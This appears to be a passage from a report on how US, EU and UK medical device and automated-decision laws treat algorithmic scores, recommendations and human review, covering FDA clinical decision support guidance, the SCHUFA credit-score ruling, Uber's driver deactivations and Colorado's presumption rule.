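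Employers can reduce the risk by giving people control in proportion to the blame they would face. A reviewer needs enough time and information to notice a mistake, and must be able to act on it without being punished for disagreeing. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an output, giving a better reason than that the system produced it. Such a record could help a radiologist who studied the scan before dismissing a flag, but it would be of little use to someone who had seven seconds and one available action.

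## How medical software rules treat information, recommendations and directives

Whether a doctor has the time and information to question an output affects who gets the blame for a mistake and, in the United States, helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. If it does, the manufacturer often needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Manufacturers can sell other software to hospitals without clearance, and the doctor may then be the main protection against its mistakes. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to care how they describe an output.

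### Three roles and three levels of seriousness

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, proposed a way to rank medical software by risk. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) distinguishes three roles for an output:

- It informs clinical management if it lists treatment options or gathers relevant data without prompting immediate action.
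- It drives clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by picking up early signs of a disease.
- It treats or diagnoses if someone will act on it immediately or soon.

The role and the seriousness of the patient's situation together give a category from I, the lowest risk, to IV.

| Role | Non-serious | Serious | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | I | I | II |
| Drive | I | II | III |
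| Treat or diagnose | II | III | IV |

A situation is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. Software that only informs doctors about a critical condition is in category II, as is software that diagnoses a non-serious condition.

These roles do not match the difference between an assessment and a recommendation. "This patient probably has sepsis" is an assessment, but the IMDRF would class it as driving care or even making a diagnosis. A list of three antibiotics is about actions, but the IMDRF would class it as only informing care. The IMDRF ranks outputs by how directly people act on them, which seems sensible because a doctor who reads that a patient has sepsis will act at once, but still has to choose from a list of antibiotics.

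### The American exemption for software that a professional can check

The IMDRF's categories have no legal force of their own, and American law draws its line elsewhere. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in detail:

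1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

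Criteria 1 and 2 are about what goes into the software, so relabeling the output can't satisfy them. Software that examines a photograph of a mole is a device whether it displays "potentially cancerous", a percentage or "remove". A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but continuous glucose monitor readings count as a pattern.

The recommendation criterion gives manufacturers a reason to call an output a recommendation. It covers only advice to professionals, so software that gives the same advice to patients is a device.

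The FDA suggests that manufacturers meet the review criterion by explaining whom the software is for, what information it uses, how they developed and tested it, and what is missing from a particular patient's data. In one of the agency's examples, software lists follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor remains free to choose, but the software is still a device because the doctor can't find out which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the 100,000 cases in its training data resemble the doctor's own patients, or what most influenced the options.

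Software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion no matter how good its documentation is, because the FDA thinks a doctor in an emergency probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice.

The review criterion concerns what the manufacturer intends the software to make possible, not what doctors do with it. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability. Such a test could show whether doctors understand the explanation, but probably not whether they will still read it after six months on a busy ward.

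### One recommendation or several

The Cures Act does not define "supporting or providing recommendations", and the FDA's interpretation has changed. In a 2019 draft, the agency proposed not to regulate some low-risk software that informed care for non-serious conditions, even if the professional could not review the basis for its recommendations. It dropped that policy in its final guidance in September 2022, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The agency also does not use the IMDRF's framework to interpret the four criteria, according to FDA slides presented in October 2022 (Fulmer and Paulsen, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*).

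The FDA instead separated recommendations from a "specific" output or directive. Its 2022 text, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, treated a list of options as a recommendation, even if the software ranked them by priority. A single course of treatment, a treatment plan or a time-critical alarm failed the recommendation criterion because the FDA thought these directed professionals instead of supporting them.

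A risk score for a particular disease also counted as a specific output. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) notes that such a score could have escaped regulation under the 2019 draft. From September 2022, software that displayed "12% risk of infection" was a device, but it might not have been one if it had displayed "consider admission, antibiotics at home or another blood test" instead. A manufacturer could therefore have turned its software into a device by replacing a list of recommendations with an assessment, even if it did so to protect doctors' judgment.

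The FDA justified its policy by citing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It argued that people are more likely to accept software's output without considering other information when it gives a single output than when it gives a list. The experiments with clinicians offer mixed support for this argument, since physicians in the sepsis experiment did no worse with one recommended treatment than with several options. According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, critics also complained that the policy made developers add artificial choices even where clinical guidelines favored a single treatment.

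### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, without seeking public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA issued a slightly corrected version on January 29.

A specific output or directive still fails the recommendation criterion. But the FDA now says it will use "enforcement discretion" when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. Such software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The guidance is not binding, so the FDA could change this policy.

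One of the FDA's examples of software it does not intend to regulate recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events, which would have made regulation more likely in 2022. The FDA still intends to regulate software that predicts that risk for the next 24 hours.

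Other changes were less conspicuous:

- In 2022, software for time-critical decisions failed both the recommendation criterion and the review criterion. The FDA dropped this exclusion from its interpretation of the recommendation criterion but kept it in the review criterion. The January 29 correction removed leftover references to the old arrangement.
- The FDA deleted its argument that people accept a single output more readily than a list, but kept its argument that urgency makes automation bias worse.
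- Manufacturers may now summarize the "general approach" behind a recommendation. In 2022 the agency had asked for a summary of the "logic or methods".

The last change could affect the whole exemption, because a doctor who knows only that a recommendation came from machine learning has less information to check than one who knows how the software weighed the patient's test results.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", which makes it hard to tell how many products the new policy covers. On a strict reading, the policy covers only cases where naming the treatment makes little difference because any competent doctor would choose it anyway. Some of the FDA's examples suggest a looser reading, such as software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to either conservative treatment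 or a surgical specialist, and software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes the patient's preferences into account. Reasonable doctors could disagree about many of these patients, and part of the disagreement would be about values.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

In September 2026 the FDA still listed the January guidance as final. In August, however, it had published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid much like the IMDRF's. One side of the grid is the harm that could come from relying on a wrong output. The other side is what the software does, in four steps:

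1. It gives non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. It gives information that directs action, such as urging someone to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts on its own.

The FDA's view of a cardiovascular risk score has changed considerably. In 2022 the agency treated the score as a specific output that made software a device, and by August 2026 it used the score as its example of the least directive kind of information. However, the 2022 guidance was about whether software is a device, while the grid is about how risky a device is.

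Under the approach in the discussion paper, the FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA describes its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as a request for comments, which were due by October 19, and not as draft guidance. The law firm Covington says in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

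### In Europe, information is enough

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software that a professional can check. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation as covering medical software "intended to provide information which is used to take decisions" about diagnosis or treatment. This wording covers assessments as well as instructions.

Such software is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upward, an independent organization must assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale.

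Read literally, Rule 11 would put a large share of medical software in class III, because a wrong decision about any dangerous disease can kill. Official EU guidance softens the rule by referring to the IMDRF's framework. Cite Medical's *Using the IMDRF Classification to Apply Rule 11* illustrates the effect with a diagnostic app for a very serious disease. The app is in class IIa if it "informs of options for diagnosis", in class IIb if it "aids in diagnosis", and possibly in class III if it makes the diagnosis itself.

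In Europe, the role of an output can lower the software's class, but the software must still be assessed. Software that shows doctors a well-documented list of options may fall outside device regulation in the United States, while the same list would normally put it in class IIa in Europe.

### Three versions of sepsis software

Suppose a company develops software for treating sepsis. The software uses only symptoms, individual test results and published guidelines, so it meets the two American criteria about inputs. The company considers three versions:

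- **Options.** The patient is stable and the laboratory results are back. The software lists several antibiotics that the guidelines support, with the reasons for each.
- **One treatment.** For the same patient, the software names a single antibiotic.
- **Risk score.** The patient has no diagnosis yet. The software shows the risk of sepsis within the next six hours, so that staff can intervene in time.

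The table treats sepsis as critical and assumes that the company gives doctors all the explanations that the FDA recommends.

| Version | IMDRF | United States | EU, following the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Informs, category II | Not a device | Class IIa |
| One treatment | Drives, category III | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if no other antibiotic is clinically appropriate | Class IIb |
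| Risk score | Drives, category III | Device | Class IIb |

These classifications are open to argument. A regulator might decide that naming the antibiotic amounts to treatment, or that the risk score amounts to diagnosis, which would put the software in category IV and class III. The company might reply that a stable patient's situation is serious rather than critical, which would lower the IMDRF category.

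The single-antibiotic recommendation and the sepsis risk score rank equally under the IMDRF's framework, but the FDA may treat the risk score much more strictly, even though it is the only version that makes no recommendation. This is because a doctor choosing an antibiotic for a stable patient has time to check the guidelines, while a doctor who sees a high risk of sepsis has to act quickly.

Small changes in the software's use or inputs could matter more than the format of its output. If doctors needed the list of options in the first hour of treatment, the software would probably fail the review criterion. If it also analyzed hourly heart-rate readings, it would fail criterion 1.

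Renaming the risk score "sepsis information" would not change how the United States regulates it. The FDA specifically counts software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional as a device. Turning off the alert would probably not change this either, because the doctor would still be using the score for an urgent decision.

### Whether rewording can change the law without changing the care

The argument for the American exemption is that a professional who can check an output is a safeguard. A doctor who can see which guideline supports an antibiotic may notice that the guideline does not apply to a patient with kidney disease, whom an FDA reviewer could not have known about in advance. Exempting such software also leaves the FDA more time for products whose mistakes doctors can't catch.

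The objection is that a manufacturer may be able to escape regulation without changing how doctors use its software. Suppose the sepsis software displays "Give antibiotic A", although antibiotics B and C would also be reasonable. It doesn't qualify for the new enforcement policy, because more than one option is appropriate. The company then changes the display to "Options, best match first: A, B, C". A list in order of priority meets the recommendation criterion, so the software is no longer a device, even if doctors who gave antibiotic A to 90 of 100 patients before the change still give it to 89 of 100 afterwards.

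The company has changed more than the wording. Doctors now learn that B and C are reasonable, and the company has to explain the basis for the list. Both changes make it easier for doctors to notice a mistake. But the company does not have to show that doctors do notice mistakes, and the radiology experiment, in which physicians often followed a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list, suggests that they may not.

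The four criteria also do not cover how hard it is for a doctor to override the software. A hospital could require a written reason from any doctor who skips the first antibiotic on the list. The list would then work much like an instruction, but the policy would not by itself make the software a device, because it is not part of what the manufacturer intended.

European classification has a similar weakness. It depends almost entirely on what a manufacturer claims the software does, not on how it works, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026). A company might move its app from class IIb to class IIa by claiming it "informs" instead of "aids". The consequences are less serious than in the United States because an independent organization must still be involved.

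JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that labels or marketing that suggest time-critical use can bring even lower-risk software under the FDA's oversight. A company could lose the exemption by advertising its product as a lifesaver, even if the manual calls it a reference tool.

Regulators could test the assumption behind the exemption. They could ask manufacturers to give doctors some deliberately wrong recommendations, with the explanations and time they would have at work, and count how many mistakes the doctors catch. If doctors caught few, the software would need outside review even if it displayed a list. But such tests would be expensive, and a small developer might find them almost as burdensome as the regulation it was trying to avoid.

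## When the law counts a score or recommendation as a decision

Whether medical device law covers a piece of software depends mostly on what the manufacturer intends it to do. Laws on automated decisions apply when an organization uses an output in dealing with a person, as when a bank refuses a loan or an employer rejects an applicant. The applicant may have a right to an explanation or a human review if the law treats the output as the decision, but may have neither if the law treats it as advice to an employee who then decided.

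Some laws stop applying once a suitable person reviews an algorithm's output, which gives organizations a reason to point to a human reviewer. Whether other laws apply depends on how much the output affected the result, regardless of who signed it.

### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This works as a ban unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

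On a simple reading, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. A company that only sells scores to banks could avoid it even more easily, because it doesn't refuse anyone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took roughly this position in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

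The court worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA produced the score automatically from personal data, so the score met this condition.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that banks drew strongly on the score, and that they refused a loan in almost all cases where it was too low.

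The court concluded that when a score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

A probability of repayment does not specify an action, so the score would normally count as an assessment. But the court considered how banks used the score, and it placed the decision before anyone at the bank was involved. The quality of the bank employees' review therefore no longer mattered, and the court did not find that they had reviewed OQ's application carelessly.

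The court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not made a decision. The bank might have to explain the refusal but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Splitting the work between two companies could thus let them avoid a duty that a single company would have.

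How far the judgment reaches depends on the facts of each case. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could be a decision at one bank and merely information at another. The court gave no figure for "strongly", so it is unclear whether a score would still count as a decision if a bank refused 70% of applicants with low scores instead of almost all of them.

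The finding also shows only that banks' decisions agreed with the score, not that banks deferred to it. They might have refused many of the same people without it. This is a minor problem for credit scores, because banks buy them largely for information they don't otherwise have. It would be a bigger problem for a tool like the one ICE uses, which its designers adjusted to match the decisions staff were already making.

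The finding also covers only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score but still check the income of everyone with a high one. The score would then determine refusals but not approvals.

The judgment did not outlaw credit scoring, and SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions. The German court had to decide whether German law authorized SCHUFA's scoring, and it had serious doubts because the German provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

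### Symbolic review at Uber

SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies. When one company both runs the software and employs the reviewer, a court has to ask what the reviewer contributed.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its app over suspected fraud as automated, in a case brought by the drivers. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic. The courts' opposite conclusions about the same review suggest that much depends on what a company can prove about its staff's work.

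In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*). Uber's software tracked driving behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected possible fraud, and some drivers with persistently low ratings lost their accounts permanently. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers that it was making automated decisions about them.

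Uber is appealing and calls the fine disproportionate. It says that people are involved in these decisions today and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. The authority says the violations have stopped, so both may be right about Uber's current practice.

Hennis, a consultant, suggests three tests of whether a review is real. The reviewer must be able to reach a different outcome, must see why the software flagged this person, and must have the time, training and standing to disagree. These tests are sensible, but Hennis also wants reviewers to override the software often enough to prove that they can. A reviewer of a very accurate tool would rarely have a good reason to override it, and a quota of overrides would make the decisions worse.

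### What meaningful human involvement exempts in Britain

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the new rules, in force since February 5, 2026, an organization can generally make solely automated decisions if it provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards in the new Article 22C let people get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

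None of these safeguards applies if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. According to Huq, this is true even when AI materially influenced the outcome. Suppose a council's software recommends refusing a housing application, and an official reads the file, hesitates and then follows the recommendation. The software may have changed the outcome, but the applicant can't invoke Article 22C.

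*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that under British data protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also something an organization may have to provide. An organization that reviews each case properly before deciding may avoid the duty to offer a review afterwards. That seems reasonable if the first review was thorough, but the applicant cannot easily find out whether it was.

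Organizations can be wrong about whether their decisions are solely automated. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, it concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realizing it. They presumably believed that someone in the hiring process counted as a human in the loop. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the mistake is.

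Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the same problem on September 14, 2026. In its report, quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee said that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the software's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission to act on their own judgment and enough time to do so.

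Taken literally, the committee's standard would disqualify nearly every review unless staff recorded their own view before seeing the output. Almost any output a reviewer sees first might shape the reviewer's view a little. The word "simply" allows a milder reading, in which the output may influence reviewers as long as they have other grounds for their conclusion.

The committee's recommendations are not law. Others object to the new rules themselves, not just to how organizations might interpret them. Computer Weekly reports that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the new legislation had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making".

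### A duty to ask whether the tool works

An official can study an applicant's file closely and still know nothing about the tool that flagged it. Huq argues that older British law already covers this situation, whether the tool's output is a recommendation or an assessment.

The argument rests on the *Tameside* case of 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, but it had little time to choose the next year's intake and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to drop it. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the education secretary had addressed the right issue and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not informed himself adequately, because he had not found out whether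 the council could manage without them.

Huq would apply the second question to software. If an official relies heavily on a risk score, the information needed for a rational decision may include whether the tool suits the task and how reliable it is. The official may then have to look into the tool as well as the case. How much they must investigate would depend on the power being used and how heavily they rely on the tool.

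This would close part of the gap in Article 22C. In the housing example, reading the file might make the official's involvement meaningful, and the applicant would then lose the safeguards. But the applicant could still challenge the refusal in court if nobody at the council had checked whether the software worked for applicants like this one.

Such a challenge would be hard to win. Public authorities decide how far to inquire, and even if another question would have been sensible, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. Huq mentions that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at stake. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because heavier reliance on a tool makes information about it more central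 to the decision.

Huq argues that courts should apply *Tameside* to AI in this way, but does not report that they have done so. The duty also binds only public authorities, so a bank's customer could not use it against the bank.

### Colorado presumes that a score mattered

Under Colorado's law, once the person deciding has seen a score, the state presumes that the score affected the decision unless the organization shows otherwise.

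Colorado's law covers technology used to "materially influence" decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires that the output be more than a trivial factor in the decision and that it affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying. The definition lists both scoring and recommending, so calling a recommendation an assessment doesn't change whether the law applies. The law doesn't cover tools that people use solely to summarize, translate or organize information for human review.

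The definition leaves open how small a factor has to be before it counts as trivial. In August 2026 the department proposed two answers:

- Under the first, a factor is trivial only if its effect on the outcome is trifling or incidental. It doesn't become trivial just because other factors mattered more.
- Under the second, a factor can be trivial if it was not a substantial one, for example because independent information played a much larger role.

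Suppose a manager interviews two candidates, finds them equally good, and hires the one who scored 82 over the one who scored 64. The manager learned nearly everything about them from the interviews, but used the scores to choose between them. The score would count under the first proposal. Under the second, the employer could argue that the interviews played a much larger role.

Colorado's attorney general adopted the final rule on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Colorado presumes that the technology materially influenced a decision if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the organization reviewed that output before or during the decision. The August drafts applied the presumption only when the output also matched the outcome, a condition that does not appear in Staney's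 account of the final rule.

An organization can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, such as evidence that this person:

- independently reviewed or analyzed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

It can also point to a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

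In the rule's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

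Most of this evidence is about how carefully someone worked, not whether the score changed the decision. The manager with two equal candidates had time, authority, expertise and plenty of other information, but the score still determined who got the job. Even so, the employer might rebut the presumption.

A decision that differs from the software's recommendation can also mislead, because the software may still have influenced it. A manager who hires the third-ranked candidate has departed from the ranking, but might never have considered that person if the software had ranked them fortieth. Similarly, the physicians in the sepsis experiment moved away from poor recommendations but often stayed close to them.

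Better evidence, mentioned in the first August proposal, is a judgment that the manager recorded before the output was available. If the manager wrote "hire candidate 14" before seeing any scores and then hired that candidate, the score can't have caused the choice.

### What businesses object to, and what they must do

Business groups wanted a narrower rule. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked Colorado to bring the presumption back in line with the statute's wording. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, proposed the opposite presumption for general-purpose AI tools, under which they would fall outside the law whenever a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output.

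The trade association's proposal would make things simpler for a company that uses a chatbot to prepare for interviews. But giving people authority on paper doesn't ensure that they use it. ICE's officers could release people but almost never did when the tool recommended detention.

The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. If a covered tool influenced a rejection, the employer has 30 days to tell the candidate what role the tool played and 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist with it.

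The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued over the law's predecessor in April 2026. Staney writes that a court order in the case has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's decision, and that in early December the rules were adopted but not yet final.

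Employers' duties therefore begin in January, but the state may be unable to enforce them for a while. Even after that, only the attorney general can enforce them, and organizations get 60 days to fix a violation. Crenshaw notes that the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but complains that the promise is not binding.

### California's qualified reviewer

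California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but give much more weight to the reviewer. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

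The law firm Littler tells employers that they can take a tool out of California's rules entirely by meeting this test. Colorado considers similar evidence, but it starts by presuming that its law applies.

The table compares the likely results under each law for Colorado's two hiring managers, assuming the organization is large enough for California's rules to apply.

| Law | The manager reviews every candidate and also sees the scores | The manager takes the first name on the list |
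|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Outside, unless the score still plays a determining role | Covered |
| UK, Article 22C | Outside | Covered |
| California | Outside, if the manager understands the scores and can depart from them | Covered |
| Colorado | Covered, unless the employer proves the review | Covered |

The laws lead to the same result for the careless manager, but for the careful one they differ, mainly in what the employer has to prove. That difference could matter a great deal if the employer kept no records.

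A third manager is harder to classify. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and the manager carefully interviews the top ten, but nobody looks at the other 990 applications. The ranking alone decides the outcome for those 990, however thorough the interviews are. Littler concedes that adequate human involvement may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few positions. By describing only how it treats finalists, an employer could truthfully claim to have meaningful human review and still reject 99% of applicants automatically.

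### Exempting a tool before anyone uses it

All these tests look at how an organization made a decision. The EU's AI Act instead classifies the tool in advance. Software for certain sensitive purposes, including hiring and credit, normally counts as high-risk, which brings duties for its provider. Article 6(3) exempts software that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the software must do one of four things:

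- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a text;
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

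Software that checks whether a teacher's grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern could qualify under the third heading, because the teacher has already graded the work and the software's output can be compared with that judgment. Software that proposed grades first would influence the teacher's own grading.

The exemption never applies to software that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them. A tool that scores job applicants does this, so it stays high-risk even if its provider calls the score "background information" and employers review every application.

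In California, a good reviewer can take a tool outside the rules, but supplying one doesn't exempt a provider from the AI Act. Article 14 requires high-risk software to allow for human oversight in addition to meeting the Act's other requirements. Crick explains that reviewers must be made aware of automation bias and be able, where appropriate, to disregard, override or stop the output.

Article 6(3) shares a weakness with medical software rules because both let providers make the first assessment themselves. A provider might describe a tool as preparing files for caseworkers, even though the caseworkers never look beyond the summary it produces. The provider has to document its reasoning but may not know how its customers work.

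### How Homeland Security classifies its tools

The US federal government uses a narrower test for its own agencies. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, staff training and a chance for people to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

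Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, uses this wording as a loophole. The memo presumes that several of the department's tools are high-impact, but the department replied that they were not, because it did not fully rely on their outputs when making decisions.

As Froude reports it, this reply doesn't quite meet the test. The memo refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. An output could therefore be one of the main reasons for an arrest even if officers did not rely on it fully and also considered other evidence.

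The dispute is clearest for the department's surveillance towers on the border. Software analyzes the towers' camera footage to detect people, vehicles and animals, judges whether each is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item", which in effect calls the output an assessment. Froude responds that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

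Froude makes a good case that an alert is a principal basis for sending agents. It is less clear that the alert is a principal basis for what they do on arrival, since they can see for themselves whether someone is there and have to decide whether to make an arrest. A motion sensor also determines where agents go, but few people would say it decides whom to arrest. Froude answers that even an encounter with armed agents can have a significant effect on a migrant. If so, sending the agents is itself an action the memo covers.

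Froude also argues more generally that nobody can review an output independently after seeing it. That goes too far, because the clinicians in the crisis experiment saw a biased model's flags and mostly disregarded them. And an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it, so if Froude were right, it would show that the test should change, not that DHS has misapplied it.

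A court using the SCHUFA approach would want to know how often an alert leads to agents being sent, and how often agents are sent without one. Froude gives no such figures. Froude is also a critic of the department who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, and the department might defend its classifications more fully than it has in its brief public explanations.

### Whether requiring a reviewer makes things worse

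In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green criticized the whole approach, so better definitions of human involvement would not satisfy him. He reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and made two objections to them.

First, the policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, but people can't do this reliably. The evidence suggests that they often follow bad outputs and reject good ones.

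Second, oversight policies can legitimize flawed tools. Suppose an agency wants to use software that is known to make many mistakes. Under an oversight policy, the agency can say that an official checks every output, and so avoid having to defend the software itself. If the official can't catch the mistakes, the policy only reassures the public, and the official may be blamed for mistakes they couldn't control.

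Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review and approve the plan.

One possible answer to Green is that people have jobs besides catching errors. Crick cites 2023 work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, which found that a person in the loop may also be there to justify a decision, be accountable for it, slow the process down or deal with those affected. A caseworker who never improves on the software's accuracy can still listen to an applicant and explain a refusal. This limits Green's first objection but not the second, because an agency that presents such a caseworker as a check on errors still gives false reassurance.

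Another answer is to improve the conditions under which people review outputs. Johann Laux, whom Crick also cites, attributes the problem to the institution around the reviewer, particularly its incentives and the competence and information it provides. On this view, poor results from overworked reviewers are weak evidence of how well-supported reviewers could perform. Some of the evidence on clinicians is encouraging. In the trauma experiment, incorrect recommendations seldom led clinicians to abandon a right answer, but those recommendations came late, so the result may not hold for an official who sees a recommendation before opening the file.

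These answers support requiring oversight only where someone has shown that it works, which is close to what Green proposed. Colorado's rule partly meets this standard. To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence that a manager had the time, expertise and authority to review a candidate properly, but not that its managers notice when a score is wrong. An employer could therefore prove that it carefully reviewed every person it hired and still not know whether those reviews had ever corrected a mistake.
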